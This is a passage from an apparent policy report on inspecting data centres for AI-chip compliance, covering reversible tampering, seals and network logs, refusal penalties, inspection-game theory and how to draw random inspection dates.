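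A remote check could start even sooner. Avellar and Grunewald propose an "auditor-directed walkthrough" for sites that cannot have fixed cameras. An employee carries a camera through the data centre, goes wherever the auditor says, and opens racks and shows serial numbers on request. A walkthrough could also be the first step of a physical inspection, with the auditor directing staff to named racks and having them seal the doors while the inspectors are still travelling. Seals on 50 racks would stop anyone from removing a device by hand, but they would not prevent a firmware reload over the network.

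### Asking for chips by post

Avellar and Grunewald also propose a scheme that needs no site visit. BIS would pick chips at random by serial number and tell their owners to ship them to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office within a set time, such as 24–48 hours. Staff there would check the chips and return them. A late chip, a missing chip or signs of tampering would trigger an investigation or an on-site audit.

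They rate the scheme's effectiveness as high, but they are judging how well it shows that chips have stayed in the right country. The short deadline suits that purpose because a smuggled chip may be too far away to arrive in time. It works much less well against reversible tampering, because the request names the chips and the operator can restore those few in minutes and leave the rest tampered with.

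A return request would still help against slow restorations. Shipping takes up much of the 24–48 hours, and a laboratory can look for marks that an inspector in a data centre would miss, such as traces of solder where someone had attached a device. For fast restorations, the rules could require staff to pull each named chip within minutes of the request, on a live camera, and lock it in a sealed box, so that the operator could not reach it for most of the remaining time. If the rules allowed ten minutes, however, an operator could still complete a five-minute firmware reload before pulling the chip.

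### Inspectors who never leave

The 2025 draft agreement on superintelligence discussed earlier goes further and envisages inspectors stationed permanently at data centres, so that no arrival warns the operator. If they need 15 minutes to walk to a rack, an operator who restores 50 chips an hour can still restore about 12 before they reach it.

Arms control has used resident monitors before, but for a narrower task. The US State Department's *Procedures for Continuous Monitoring*, an annex to the earlier START treaty, gave monitors at a factory's exits the right to confirm which missile-related items left and that no undeclared ones left with them. Monitors at a data centre's exits could catch chips leaving and perhaps tampering hardware arriving, but they would not see what engineers did inside. To detect reversible tampering, inspectors need free access to the racks.

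Resident inspectors can also become predictable. If they examine chips every weekday morning, the operator can undo any tampering before each check. Inspectors should randomly choose both the time of each check and the racks to examine, and they should sometimes work nights.

### Records that outlast a repair

All the measures so far are meant to get inspectors to tampered chips before the operator restores them. A record made during the tampering can make that speed unnecessary. If the record survives and the operator cannot alter it, the tampering becomes a persistent violation, which an inspector can find even if the operator knows the inspection date.

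Seals are the simplest way to do this. The IAEA's model agreement allows the agency to apply its own seals and install its own surveillance equipment where the state agrees. An operator who breaks a seal to reach a chip can restore the chip, but must also reproduce the seal well enough to match the inspectors' records. In the German fuel stores, inspectors cannot directly verify what is in a loaded cask, so they rely on seals and cameras to show that nobody has opened it. Avenhaus and Krieger mention an electronic seal that inspectors can read from outside the hall. With a similar seal on a rack of chips, inspectors could learn on the same day that someone had opened it.

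Software tampering breaks no seal, so it needs another kind of record. A forbidden training run on 2,000 chips requires the chips to exchange large amounts of data, and a recorder on the network cables could log this in three steps:

1. The recorder notes how much data passes between which chips.
2. Every hour, it computes a hash of the log and sends it to the inspecting body. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the log, and it does not reveal the log's contents.
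3. At the next visit, inspectors ask for the full log, compute the hash again and compare it with the one they received.

Because the operator has now committed to its log, it cannot delete 60 days of heavy traffic without producing a mismatch, even if it restores every chip. It also has to explain what the traffic was for.

Nuclear safeguards have a version of this called the mailbox. A fuel plant's operator deposits declarations about its material at set times and cannot revise them if inspectors come. Because the inspections are random, the operator has to decide whether to lie before it knows if anyone will check. *Some remarks relating to Short Notice Random Inspection* (1991) examined the operating conditions that such inspections need, following earlier work on centrifuge plants.

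Each type of record can reveal only certain violations. A network log should show a large training run but may not show that the operator has falsified a chip's location. A camera can show somebody swapping a network card but not a firmware reload. Designers therefore need to list the kinds of tampering they fear and check that each leaves a trace in at least one record.

Data centres also need to keep records long enough for inspectors to read them. The IAEA's 1965 safeguards system, reproduced in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), required states to keep records for at least two years. If a data centre's only inspection were a random one with a 20% chance each year, as in the German scheme but without the annual inventory check, it would have a 64% chance of going two years without a visit, and many logs would expire unread.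 Even with ten-year retention, there would be an 11% chance of no visit in that time. A yearly review of the logs, which can happen on a fixed date, solves the problem.

### If the operator can falsify the records

A hash stops the operator from changing a log afterwards, but not from recording a false one in the first place. The operator might lay a cable that bypasses the recorder, feed the camera synthetic images, or extract the recorder's signing key and use it to sign false logs. A state that can defeat a chip's safeguards may well be able to defeat a recorder too, particularly if both rely on the same kind of security hardware.

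The danger is greatest when a regime has already relaxed its notice rules because it trusts the records. Avenhaus and Krieger note that when two checks are independent, the chance that both miss a violation is the product of their separate chances of missing it:

β = β<sub>1</sub> × β<sub>2</sub>.

Suppose the operator has a 50% chance of being able to falsify the records, and the records reveal the tampering if it can't. With 24 hours' notice, the physical examination in the running example misses the tampering only 1.5% of the time, so the two checks together miss it less than 1% of the time. With 48 hours' notice, the examination always misses it, so the two checks together miss it 50% of the time. An operator that tampers with no more chips than it can restore in 24 hours also has a 50% chance of escaping detection under the shorter notice.

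The product also overstates the protection if one skill defeats both checks. An operator who can forge a chip's attestation might use the same method to forge the recorder's signature, and the second check would then add little. Inspectors do better to combine records that fail for different reasons, such as a network log, a physical seal and a power meter. They should own the equipment where they can, and test it by causing events it should record.

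Surveillance therefore seems a poor justification for long notice at data centres, at least until someone has tried hard to fool it. The IAEA can accept 24 hours' notice at a fuel store because it has decades of experience using cameras and seals on very heavy objects. A regime for chips would start with untested recorders, so it should keep notice as short as possible while inspectors learn how far to trust them.

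### Refusal and delay

An operator with tampered chips can also keep the inspectors out. Each hour they wait at the gate adds an hour of notice, enough to restore another 50 chips in the example, and refusing entry outright gives the operator as long as it wants.

The end of New START's inspections shows how slowly states may respond. Russia suspended inspections in August 2022, citing COVID-19 and obstacles facing its own inspectors, according to Meduza's *Russia suspends inspections stipulated in New START arms control treaty* (2022). Russia called the suspension temporary and said it did not violate the treaty. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the United States declared Russia in breach on 31 January 2023, and Russia suspended its participation altogether three weeks later. The finding of breach came 176 days after Russia suspended inspections, nearly enough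 time for three of the 60-day runs in the example.

Penalties for refusal therefore need to be nearly as severe as those for tampering. If a visit would catch the operator with probability *d* and the penalty for being caught is *F*, the operator faces an average penalty of *d* × *F* by letting the inspectors in. An operator who cares only about the penalty will refuse whenever the penalty for refusal is lower than that. With a 98.5% chance of detection, the penalty for refusal must be at least 98.5% of the penalty for a proven violation. A regime that improves its inspections without raising the penalty for refusal may get more refusals.

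But a rule that treated every late start to an inspection as a violation would soon lose the support of honest operators, who sometimes have fires and power cuts. The IAEA's model agreement has a reasonable procedure that allows for emergencies without exempting the state from verification. If unusual circumstances require a state to limit access for an extended period, the state and the agency must promptly arrange another way for the agency to do its job, and the agency's director reports the arrangement to its governing board.

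For chips, the freeze and its records could serve as the substitute. An operator with a real emergency would tell the inspecting body at once, leave the chips alone as far as safety allows, and keep the cameras and network recorders running. If the records are complete when the inspectors get in, the delay has probably done little harm. If the operator delayed the inspectors and the records have a gap, the regime should presume a violation unless the operator shows otherwise. The rules should set the time limit in advance, in hours, because negotiating it during a refusal may take governments months.

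## What inspection games prove about the choice of dates

Short notice achieves little if the operator can predict the date, so the inspecting body has to choose its dates knowing that the operator will try to guess them. Game theorists call such problems inspection games. The study of these games began with arms control in the 1960s and has since spread to auditing, insurance and environmental monitoring, according to *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002).

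An inspection game has two players: an inspector with a limited number of visits and an operator who may want to break a rule. Each chooses a plan, and the two plans together determine each player's payoff, a number for how well that player does. In the simplest games, one player gains exactly what the other loses.

Suppose the inspector can visit in one of two months and the operator must tamper in exactly one of them. If the inspector always comes in the first month, the operator tampers in the second and is never caught. If the inspector tosses a fair coin, the operator has a 50% chance of being caught whichever month it picks. If the operator also tosses a coin, the inspector has a 50% chance of catching it whichever month the inspector picks. Neither can then do better by changing only its own plan, and game theorists call such a pair of plans an equilibrium. A plan that leaves the choice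 to chance is called a mixed strategy.

The inspector randomizes because an operator facing a fixed inspection date can always undo its tampering beforehand. If the date is random, the operator can't be sure of undoing it in time, even if it knows the probability of each date, as long as it doesn't know which one was chosen.

### Dresher's game

Melvin Dresher extended this to many periods in a 1962 memorandum for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, describe his game as played between a customs inspector and a smuggler. The inspector has *k* visits to spread over *n* periods. The smuggler knows *k*, sees each visit as it happens, and is caught only if the inspector visits in the same period when he acts.

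If the smuggler has to act once, the inspector's best plan is to pick *k* of the *n* periods at random, with every combination equally likely. The chance of catching him is then *k*/*n*, or 25% for three visits in twelve months. If a visit detects the act only with probability *d*, the chance is *d* × *k*/*n*.

Watching the visits doesn't help him, because every way of waiting carries the same 25% risk. If he waits until all three visits are over, he fails when the last one comes in December, because he then has to act that month too. The chance of a December visit is 25%. Other ways of waiting give the same figure. A visit in January lowers the risk in February from 25% to 18% (2/11), and a January without a visit raises it to 27% (3/11). A January without a visit is three times as likely as one with a visit, so the average risk is still 25%.

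An operator of AI chips can choose not to tamper, and this changes the best plan. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel 2016) solves a small case with two months and one visit. The operator gains 1 from undetected tampering, loses 1 if caught, and gets 0 for not tampering. The table shows the operator's payoff.

| | Operator waits in month 1 | Operator tampers in month 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Visit in month 1 | 1 (it tampers safely in month 2) | −1 (caught) |
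| No visit in month 1 | 0 (a visit in month 2 is certain, so it behaves) | 1 (undetected) |

Let *p* be the chance of a visit in month 1. Tampering at once gains the operator (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p* on average, and waiting gains *p*. The inspector minimizes the larger of the two by making them equal, which gives *p* = 1/3. The operator's average gain is then also 1/3.

The visit is thus twice as likely in the second month as in the first. An operator that waits and sees no visit in month 1 knows that one will come in month 2, so it behaves and loses nothing. The inspector has to make waiting less attractive by scheduling the visit for month 2 more often. For one visit in *n* periods and a penalty of *b* times the gain, von Stengel finds that the first *n* − 1 periods should be equally likely and the last one 1 + *b* times as likely as each of them. With twelve months and a penalty of ten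 times the gain, half of all visits would fall in the twelfth month.

This bias towards December arises only because the game ends there. Chip inspections would presumably continue the next year, so there would be no last month to favour. Fixing the number of visits is also awkward in practice, because if all three happen by April, the operator knows it can tamper safely for the other eight months. Von Stengel suggests, as an extension, that a treaty could fix an overall frequency of visits instead of a number.

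### Repeated violations

In von Stengel's main model, the operator can violate several times, keeps the gain from each undetected violation, and stops when it is caught. His example is a series of thefts of nuclear material, where the last theft is worth the most because it completes a bomb. A forbidden training run that the operator saves and resumes has the same structure.

The inspector's best plan does not depend on how many violations the operator intends or has already committed undetected. This helps with reversible tampering, because inspectors who find clean chips can use the same plan without knowing whether the operator tampered with them earlier.

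The result holds only if the penalty for each violation is proportional to what that violation would have gained, a condition von Stengel proves to be necessary. A fixed penalty, such as losing the right to buy chips, would break this condition if the last month of a run is worth far more than the earlier ones. The inspector's best plan might then depend on how far the run has progressed, which the inspector does not know.

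Von Stengel's formula can be applied to an operator that needs two months of tampering, not necessarily in a row, and gains only if it completes both. Suppose that the inspector has three visits in the year and that being caught costs the operator nothing beyond the run. The inspector should again pick the months with equal probability. The operator's chance of finishing is the chance that three randomly chosen months all miss two given ones:

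(10/12) × (9/11) × (8/10) ≈ 55%.

If it needs six months, the chance falls to 9%. If it knew the dates of the three visits, it could be certain of finishing either run in the nine months without a visit.

In this example, both players choose for a whole month at a time, which is unrealistic because a real operator that sees the inspectors leave on 3 May can tamper for the rest of May. If the players choose day by day instead, an operator that needs 60 days of tampering has a 58% chance of finishing, so the correction is small here. The calculation also leaves out the time needed to set up and undo the tampering, and it assumes that inspectors give no notice and that their examination is perfect.

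### When the inspector wants the earliest detection

Nuclear safeguards have a different aim, described in the IAEA's model agreement as "timely detection", so Avenhaus and Krieger measure success by the time between the start of a violation and its discovery. They call this "playing for time" because the operator wants the interval to be long and the inspector wants it to be short. They regard this measure as second best and chose it because nobody had estimated what a state would gain from a violation or lose by being caught.

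Their main example is a store for spent nuclear fuel. A full inventory check at the end of each year always finds any violation. In between, the inspector can make one extra visit, at the end of the first, second or third quarter. The operator does best to start a violation at the beginning of the year or just after one of these dates. If the inspector never misses a violation during the extra visit, the time to detection in quarters is as follows:

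| Violation starts | Visit after quarter 1 | Visit after quarter 2 | Visit after quarter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the beginning of the year | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| After quarter 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| After quarter 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| After quarter 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The 3 in the second row applies when the operator starts the violation just after the inspector leaves, so nobody finds it until the inventory check. If the operator knows the inspection date, the inspector's best choice is mid-year, because the violation then lasts at most two quarters. With either of the other dates, it could last three.

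The best random plan is to visit after the first quarter with probability 1/3, after the second with probability 1/2 and after the third with probability 1/6. An operator that starts at the beginning of the year then expects to last

1 × 1/3 + 2 × 1/2 + 3 × 1/6 = 11/6 quarters,

and starting after the first or second quarter gives the same answer. Randomizing therefore cuts the expected time to detection from six months to five and a half.

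### How the plan changes when visits can miss

The best plan shifts towards the first date as the chance that a visit misses the violation (β) increases. The table below follows from Avenhaus and Krieger's formulas.

| Detection probability (1 − β) | After quarter 1 | After quarter 2 | After quarter 3 | Expected time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 33% | 50% | 17% | 5.5 months |
| 90% | 37% | 56% | 7% | 5.8 months |
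| 60% | 56% | 44% | 0% | 7.4 months |
| 36% | 93% | 7% | 0% | 8.8 months |
| 24% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 9.8 months |

A violation that a weak inspection misses lasts until the end of the year, so the operator gains most by starting in January. The inspector responds by coming early. Once β exceeds 2/3, the inspector should always come after the first quarter instead of randomizing the date.

Avenhaus and Krieger make a mistake when they apply this to their fuel store. They give the inspector two hours, which is enough to check 24 of 100 seals at five minutes each. Only one seal is broken, so by their own formula the chance of finding it is 24/100. The chance of missing it, β, is therefore 0.76, but they enter it as 0.24. With that value, the inspector should choose at random between the first two dates and can expect to find the violation after 6.4 months. With the correct value, the inspector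 should always come after the first quarter and the expected time is 9.8 months, so randomizing has no value in this example. It would help only if the inspector checked at least 34 seals, and even with 36, which takes three hours, 93% of the visits would fall on the first date.

An inspector can use the same model to compare a few thorough visits with many brief ones. To detect a violation within six months on average, the inspector can check 84 seals in one visit, 50 in each of two visits, or 46 in each of three, for totals of 84, 100 and 138. (The study gives the last total as 108, another slip.) One thorough visit needs the fewest checks and also saves on travel.

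### Visits on any date that the operator cannot see

The gain from randomizing is larger if the inspector can come on any day. *Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections* (Diamond, 1982) solves this version for any fixed number of inspections. Diamond assumed that the operator does not see the inspections, so it cannot adjust its plans after one.

For one perfect inspection in a year, the inspector draws a random number *u* between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and inspects at

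*t* = 12 × (1 − e<sup>−*u*</sup>) months.

A draw of 0.5, for example, gives a date 4.7 months into the year. Whenever the operator starts, its expected time to detection is at most 12/e, or about 4.4 months, compared with six months for a known mid-year date. The formula in Avenhaus and Krieger's account has a sign error and produces negative dates. The version above follows from the probability distribution they give alongside it.

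Even *u* = 1 gives a date 7.6 months into the year, so the inspector never comes after about 19 August. In Diamond's game, the operator gains little by starting a violation late, because one that starts in September will still be there at the inventory check in December.

With two inspections, the expected time falls to about 2.6 months, compared with four months for evenly spaced dates that the operator knows. However, a single random number determines both dates, so an operator that knew the plan and saw the first inspection could calculate the exact date of the second. For example, if the first inspection comes 2.6 months into the year, the second always comes at 7.8 months.

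Diamond's assumption might suit a remote check that leaves no trace at the site, such as reading a network recorder from outside, but it does not suit inspectors who walk into a data centre.

### If the operator sees each visit

Avenhaus and Krieger also solve the game for an operator that watches the visits and decides after each one whether to start. With one visit at time *t* in a year of length *t*<sub>0</sub>, the operator has two sensible choices:

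- **Start at once.** The violation lasts (1 − β) × *t* + β × *t*<sub>0</sub> on average.
- **Start just after the visit.** It lasts *t*<sub>0</sub> − *t*, until the inventory check.

The inspector does best to make these equal, which gives

*t* = *t*<sub>0</sub> × (1 − β)/(2 − β).

A single perfect visit, one that catches every violation, should come in the middle of the year, which makes the expected time to detection six months. If the visit misses half of all violations, it should come after four months, and the expected time is eight months. Two perfect visits should divide the year into three equal parts.

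None of these dates is random, and the inspector could even announce them, because the operator gains nothing from knowing them in advance. Avenhaus and Krieger acknowledge that this result is surprising for a study of unannounced inspections. They still recommend these dates to cautious inspectorates, because the dates follow from the least favourable assumption about what the operator can see. For one visit, a random date with the same average does equally well.

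In a 2011 follow-up, Avenhaus and Krieger modelled two visits, each with some probability of raising a false alarm about an honest operator, and found that the best dates were still fixed rather than random. They conclude that planners can ignore false alarms, assuming the operator's expected loss from them is very small. In their numerical illustration, that loss is a tenth of what a whole year of undetected violation is worth, and it moves the visits from months 3 and 6 to about months 2 and 4.5. A data centre that had to halt a customer's work after every false alarm might therefore need to take them into account.

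### When detection has a deadline

Some violations do their harm at a particular moment, so finding them later is of little use. In what Avenhaus and Krieger call a critical time game, the inspector wins only by finding the violation within a set period after it starts. For nuclear material, that period is the time needed to turn the material into bomb parts, and for AI chips it would be the breakout time, which ends when the forbidden run finishes.

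In another game at the same fuel store, the inspector makes one perfect visit and has to find the violation within one quarter. The best plan is to choose each of the three dates with probability 1/3, which gives a 1/3 chance of detection in time. If the operator knew the date, that chance would be zero, because the operator could start the violation just after the visit or more than a quarter before it. Only the inspector's aim differs from the earlier game, where randomizing saved two weeks.

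Avenhaus and Krieger still prefer to measure the time to detection. They argue that governments may take weeks or months to respond to a violation, so a deadline measured in days matters little in practice. This objection is weaker for chips if the regime can act by itself, for example by letting the chips' licences lapse. Avenhaus and Krieger also examine a game in which both players care about both aims. The inspector's best plan then depends on how the operator weighs the two aims. As the operator gives the deadline more weight, the probability of the third date rises from 1/6 to 1/3, while that of the first stays at about 1/3.

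### Which game resembles reversible tampering

The detection-time games and the critical time game all assume a persistent violation, such as a broken seal, so even an operator that knows every date cannot escape the inventory check. Predictable dates only delay detection, and randomizing them can remove at most part of that delay, from none to about a third in the cases above.

An operator that can restore its chips escapes detection at every visit it expects, including the inventory check. If an inspectorate used Diamond's plan for one visit a year, such an operator could tamper without risk from 20 August until shortly before the December check, which is long enough for two of the 60-day runs in the running example. The fixed dates that Avenhaus and Krieger recommend as the safe choice would never catch it. Both plans correctly solve a different problem, in which tampering stays detectable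 until the next visit.

Dresher's game is much closer, because the visit has to coincide with the act. A known date is useless to the inspector there, and a random one gives a chance of *k*/*n*. The need to coincide can also make frequent visits more valuable than thorough ones. In the running example with 24 hours' notice, examining 50 chips with a perfect test already gives a 98.5% chance of finding the tampering if it is present. Examining 500 would add at most 1.5 percentage points, while a second visit in the year would nearly double the chance of coming at the right time.

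Dresher's game, like Avenhaus and Krieger's games, leaves out advance notice, so none of them includes visits that fail because the operator had time to restore its chips. To apply any of these games to chips, a planner has to add the notice and restoration times. The planner also has to replace the fixed number of visits with a rule under which the operator never knows it is safe from a visit, such as a constant-hazard schedule, on which a visit is equally likely every day.

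## Drawing dates when a violation can be undone

To catch reversible tampering, inspectors have to arrive while it is still in place. On a constant-hazard schedule, the chance of a visit is the same every day, so the operator can't pick a safer time to tamper. In the simplest version, a computer draws a random number every morning, and the inspectors go if it falls below a fixed threshold. An average of four visits a year requires a daily chance of 4/365, or about 1.1%.

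The draws are independent, so the operator can't use the dates of past visits to predict the next one. The chance of a visit is 1.1% each day, whether the last visit was yesterday or eight months ago. If the chance varied around the same average, it would fall below 1.1% on some days, and an operator that could identify those days would tamper on them.

### The chance of catching a violation

Let *p* be the chance of a visit on any given day and *d* the chance that the visit detects the tampering. On each day at risk, the operator escapes with probability 1 − *pd*. It has to escape on all *L* of those days, so the chance of detection is

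1 − (1 − *pd*)<sup>*L*</sup>.

Here *L* is the period *T* + *r* − *n* from the earlier calculation, in days. If inspectors can come at any moment, each day divides into many short steps, each with a proportionally smaller chance of a visit. As the steps get shorter, the formula approaches

1 − e<sup>−*λdL*</sup>,

where *λ* is the average number of visits per day.

In the running example, the forbidden run takes 60 days and restoration takes 40 hours. With two hours' notice, *L* is 61.6 days and *d* is nearly 1. Both formulas then give a 49% chance of detection with four visits a year.

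Both formulas assume that each visit has an independent chance of recognising the tampering. If there is a 50% chance that the test cannot recognise the operator's technique at all, as in the earlier example, the overall chance of detection drops to about 25%.

An operator might hope to lower its risk by tampering in short episodes. But the chance of escaping two episodes of *L*<sub>1</sub> and *L*<sub>2</sub> days is

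(1 − *pd*)<sup>*L*<sub>1</sub></sup> × (1 − *pd*)<sup>*L*<sub>2</sub></sup> = (1 − *pd*)<sup>*L*<sub>1</sub> + *L*<sub>2</sub></sup>,

so only the total matters. Splitting actually makes things worse for the operator, because every episode ends with a restoration during which inspectors can still find tampered chips. Ten episodes of six days each would expose it for 75.8 days and raise the chance of detection from 49% to 56%. On known dates, the operator could split the same run between visits at no risk and lose only about a week.

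### When regular visits do better

Random dates are not always the best choice, and several branches of theory help explain when they are. *Patrolling games* (Alpern, Morton and Papadaki, 2011) models a guard who walks through a network of places, such as the rooms of an art gallery. An attacker picks a room and needs a certain number of consecutive periods there without the guard. As with reversible tampering, a visit only helps if it happens during the attack.

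In such a game, regular patrols are enough if the guard returns to every room before anyone could finish an attack. A visit every 60 days would not stop a 60-day training run, however, because the operator can save the run and resume it later. The interval between visits must therefore be shorter than the shortest useful episode. In the running example, that episode lasts little more than the 80 hours needed for set-up and restoration, so inspectors would have to visit about every three days, which few regimes could sustain.

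If patrols are less frequent than that, an attacker who watches them can exploit their regularity. *Optimal Patrol of a Perimeter* (2019) gives the example of a defender who sends out 40 patrollers over 12 hours, and an attacker who needs ten minutes and can hide nearby for up to an hour. Evenly spaced patrollers would pass every 18 minutes, so the attacker could wait for one to pass and finish with eight minutes to spare. The paper analyses random schedules in which patrol times depend less on each other, so an attacker gains less by watching.

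*FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) studies a similar problem in computer security. An attacker and a defender compete for control of something like a server. Either can take control at any time by accepting a penalty, and neither learns of the other's moves until it makes its own. One suggested application is a cloud provider that quietly downgrades a customer's service between audits, which closely resembles an operator that tampers with its chips between visits.

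The defender's best schedule depends on what the attacker can observe. If the attacker observes nothing, the defender should move at regular intervals from a random starting date. This beats any other schedule with the same average rate and independently drawn intervals. In the running example, visits every 91 days from a random start have a 67% chance of catching an operator that has not yet seen one, compared with 49% on a constant-hazard schedule. Regular visits do better because they never fall twice within the same run, which sometimes happens on a constant-hazard schedule and wastes a visit.

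But if the attacker learns when the defender last moved, it can move right afterwards and keep control most of the time. Inspectors who walk into a data centre cannot hide their visit, so the 67% falls to zero after the first one. On a constant-hazard schedule, the figure stays at 49%. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that on such a schedule, knowing the defender's last move does not help the attacker, whose best response is to move at regular intervals.

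The best schedule also depends on the purpose of the visits. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, conclude that random inspections with a constant hazard rate are the cheapest way to make a firm keep up its quality, while periodic reviews are better if the regulator mainly wants information. A review soon after the last one would reveal little, because quality takes time to change. When both aims matter, they recommend a "holiday" without inspections after each visit, followed by inspections at random.

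In their model, a firm still has a reason to behave during the holiday, because its quality carries over to the next inspection. Tampering does not carry over once it is undone, so a chip operator could tamper throughout the holiday. Inspectors also cannot assume that little has changed since their last visit, because the operator can start tampering as soon as they leave.

Economists have also found cases in which regular visits are the cheapest way to keep someone honest. Suppose a worker's lapses leave lasting evidence, and the worker loses the job if an inspector finds it. If the task is to achieve a breakthrough, slacking delays the end of the project, and regular visits are cheapest. If the task is to prevent a breakdown, a worker who slacks may cause one and lose the job long before a distant visit, so early visits do most to deter slacking. Random dates then work better because some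 are early.

The case for regular visits depends on the evidence lasting. If the inspected party can clean up quickly before a scheduled visit, random visits are better. Reversible tampering is an extreme case of this. The operator also sees every visit, and the regime mainly aims to prevent tampering, so chips seem to meet all the conditions that favour a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of a visit at every moment. That would change if engineers could make every kind of tampering leave a permanent mark.

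### Random schedules that still have safe periods

**A fixed number of visits.** Inspectorates work to annual budgets, so they may well promise four visits a year on random dates. An operator that counts the visits knows after the fourth that no inspector will come before January. Four random dates divide the year into five parts of equal average length, so the time left after the last visit averages 365/5 = 73 days. The run in the example needs about 63 days, including set-up and restoration, and at least that much time is left in 47% of years. In the other years, the operator can save its progress and continue after the next year's last visit.

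Von Stengel finds the same pattern in a version of his game where the inspector commits to a random plan in advance. The operator obeys the rules while any visits remain and is free to break them after the last one. Committing helps the inspector in his game, but under an annual quota of chip inspections, the operator would have a new safe period every year after the final visit.

The remedy is to let the number of visits vary. A constant-hazard schedule that averages four visits a year produces no visits in about 2% of years and seven or more in 11%. An inspectorate with a single site would find this hard to budget for. With ten such sites, the typical variation in the total is about 16% of the average, compared with 50% for one site.

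Operators may ask for a minimum interval between visits to limit disruption. If the inspecting body promised 14 days, the operator in the example could set up, run its chips for almost 11 days and restore them with no risk of an inspection. Six such gaps would be enough for the whole run. At four visits a year, that would take about a year and a half.

US nursing homes exploit a similar weakness. Their inspections are typically unannounced but often follow a predictable schedule. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi found in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* that the homes reduce their effort in the low-risk period after an inspection and increase it as the next one approaches, and that patient survival follows the same pattern.

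A very short gap after each inspection may do no harm. In experiments by van Dijk and colleagues, the defender did better by waiting a fixed time after each move before the random wait began. For chips, the gap has to be shorter than set-up and restoration combined, or the operator can tamper with the chips and restore them before another inspection is possible. A three-day gap would be short enough in the running example, but if the operator can reload firmware in minutes, almost any gap is too long.

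Inspections that start on a random date and then follow fixed intervals are easy to plan, but an operator that knows the interval can work out every later date from the first visit. Some security models use this schedule, including *BG-FlipIn* (2025), which extends FlipIt to attackers with help from insiders.

The inspecting body should draw the hour of each visit as well as the date, and include nights, weekends and public holidays. Suppose that an operator needs an hour to set up a firmware attack and an hour to undo it. Inspectors can reach the chips within 15 minutes, but they come only between 9:00 and 17:00 on weekdays. The operator can set up the attack after 17:00 and undo it by 9:00, which leaves 14 safe hours for running tampered chips on each of four weeknights and 62 over the weekend, or 118 hours a week. At that rate, the 60-day run takes about 12 weeks. *Periodic Patrols on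 the Line and Other Networks* (2017) models an attack that can happen at any time of day and gives an "overnight" attack as an example.

To save on travel, a team might inspect three of an operator's sites on consecutive days. The first visit then gives the second site one day's notice and the third site two days' notice. In the running example, two days is long enough to restore every tampered chip at the third site. Each site needs its own randomly drawn date, even if this sends the team back to the same city a week later.

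### A procedure for the draw

The draw should be automatic. *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues* (2025) warns against leaving random choices to individual security staff, because their choices would not really be random. Inspectors who pick their own dates would probably avoid Christmas and hesitate to return to a site they left last week. An office separate from the inspectors should run the draw, so that nobody who deals with the operators can influence it.

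Operators and governments will also want proof that the office did not choose dates to harass one site or spare another, but the office cannot publish the dates in advance. One possible solution uses hashes, like the network recorder described earlier:

1. Before each week, the office generates a long random secret and publishes its hash.
2. Afterwards, the office takes a public number that it cannot influence, such as the result of a national lottery.
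3. Every morning, a computer hashes the secret, the public number, the name of the site and the date together, and converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. If the number is below *p*, the inspectors go. A similar calculation gives the hour.
4. When the week is over, the office reveals the secret. Auditors check it against the published hash, recompute every draw and compare the results with the visits that took place.

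The published hash prevents the office from changing its secret later, and the public number prevents it from trying many secrets beforehand and keeping one that gives convenient dates. The secret has to be long, because anyone could find a short one by hashing every possibility and looking for a match. A hash of the date alone would reveal the date, since an operator could hash all 365 dates and see which one matched.

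Revealing old secrets does no harm, because past draws do not affect future ones. But if somebody leaks the current secret, the operator can calculate the dates for the rest of the week. An office worried about this could use a new secret every day.

As few people as possible should know the result of the draw. If each person who knows about a visit has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is 2% with two people and 18% with twenty. The duty officer and the team leader need to know, but the other inspectors can learn their destination on the way. Travel bookings can also reveal a visit, as can a team that leaves its office only when there is one. The audit can show whether the office followed the draw, but checking for leaks requires separate tests.

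Officials should be free to add a visit when they have good reason, such as a tip from an employee, because an extra visit never lowers the chance of inspection on any day. They should not cancel or postpone visits for convenience, since an operator might learn to predict when they do. If a visit is impossible, the office should record the reason for the auditors.

Drawing daily makes inspections harder to organise. Avenhaus and Krieger did not study inspectors who plan visits as the year goes on, because they expected authorities to have considerable trouble organising this. *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues* notes that it is very difficult to schedule staff for random times without a lot of idle time. Inspectors on call could use some of that time to review logs or analyse remote checks.

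### Sharing a team between sites

Suppose one team covers ten sites, and each site should get an average of four visits a year. If each visit takes three days, including travel, the team will be busy elsewhere for about a quarter of the draws. Dropping those visits would cut the average at each site from four a year to about three. With a second team, both teams would be busy for only about 4% of the draws. In either case, a team should make a delayed visit as soon as it is free.

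If a regime has only one inspection team, an operator that sees it arrive at one site knows that its other sites won't be inspected until the team can get there. A three-day gap would be too short for the operator in the running example, which needs 80 hours for set-up and restoration alone, but it would be plenty for a quick firmware attack. A regime in which quick attacks are a concern therefore needs a second team more than its workload suggests.

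*Statistical Constraints* (2014) describes software that plans visits for five inspectors who cover several sites. It accepts a plan only if the gaps between visits at each site pass a statistical test for the pattern that a constant hazard produces. The aim is sound, but an inspecting body should be wary of filtering its draws this way. At the significance level in the example, the test would reject about one in ten random schedules because they look odd, for instance because they contain an unusually long gap. If long gaps can never occur, an operator that has gone months without a visit knows one is due. It is safer to use the test to check the drawing software and then accept whatever dates it draws.

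### Remote checks at random times

In a remote check, the inspecting body doesn't have to travel. It sends each chip a random number at an unpredictable moment, and the chip has a few seconds to return a signed statement of the firmware it is running. The reply must include the random number, so the operator cannot reuse an old reply. An operator who needs ten minutes to undo a firmware attack could do so before a visit with two hours' notice, but not before the reply to a remote check is due.

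Remote checks can also cover all 10,000 chips instead of a sample of 50, and they can happen far more often. With one check an hour on average, an operator would have almost no chance of running unapproved firmware undetected for a day unless it could forge the replies. Van Dijk and colleagues found that a defender whose moves cost much less than the attacker's can move so often that the attacker gives up, and remote checks may be the only inspections cheap enough for this.

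The timing still has to be random, or the operator could load the approved firmware just before each check.

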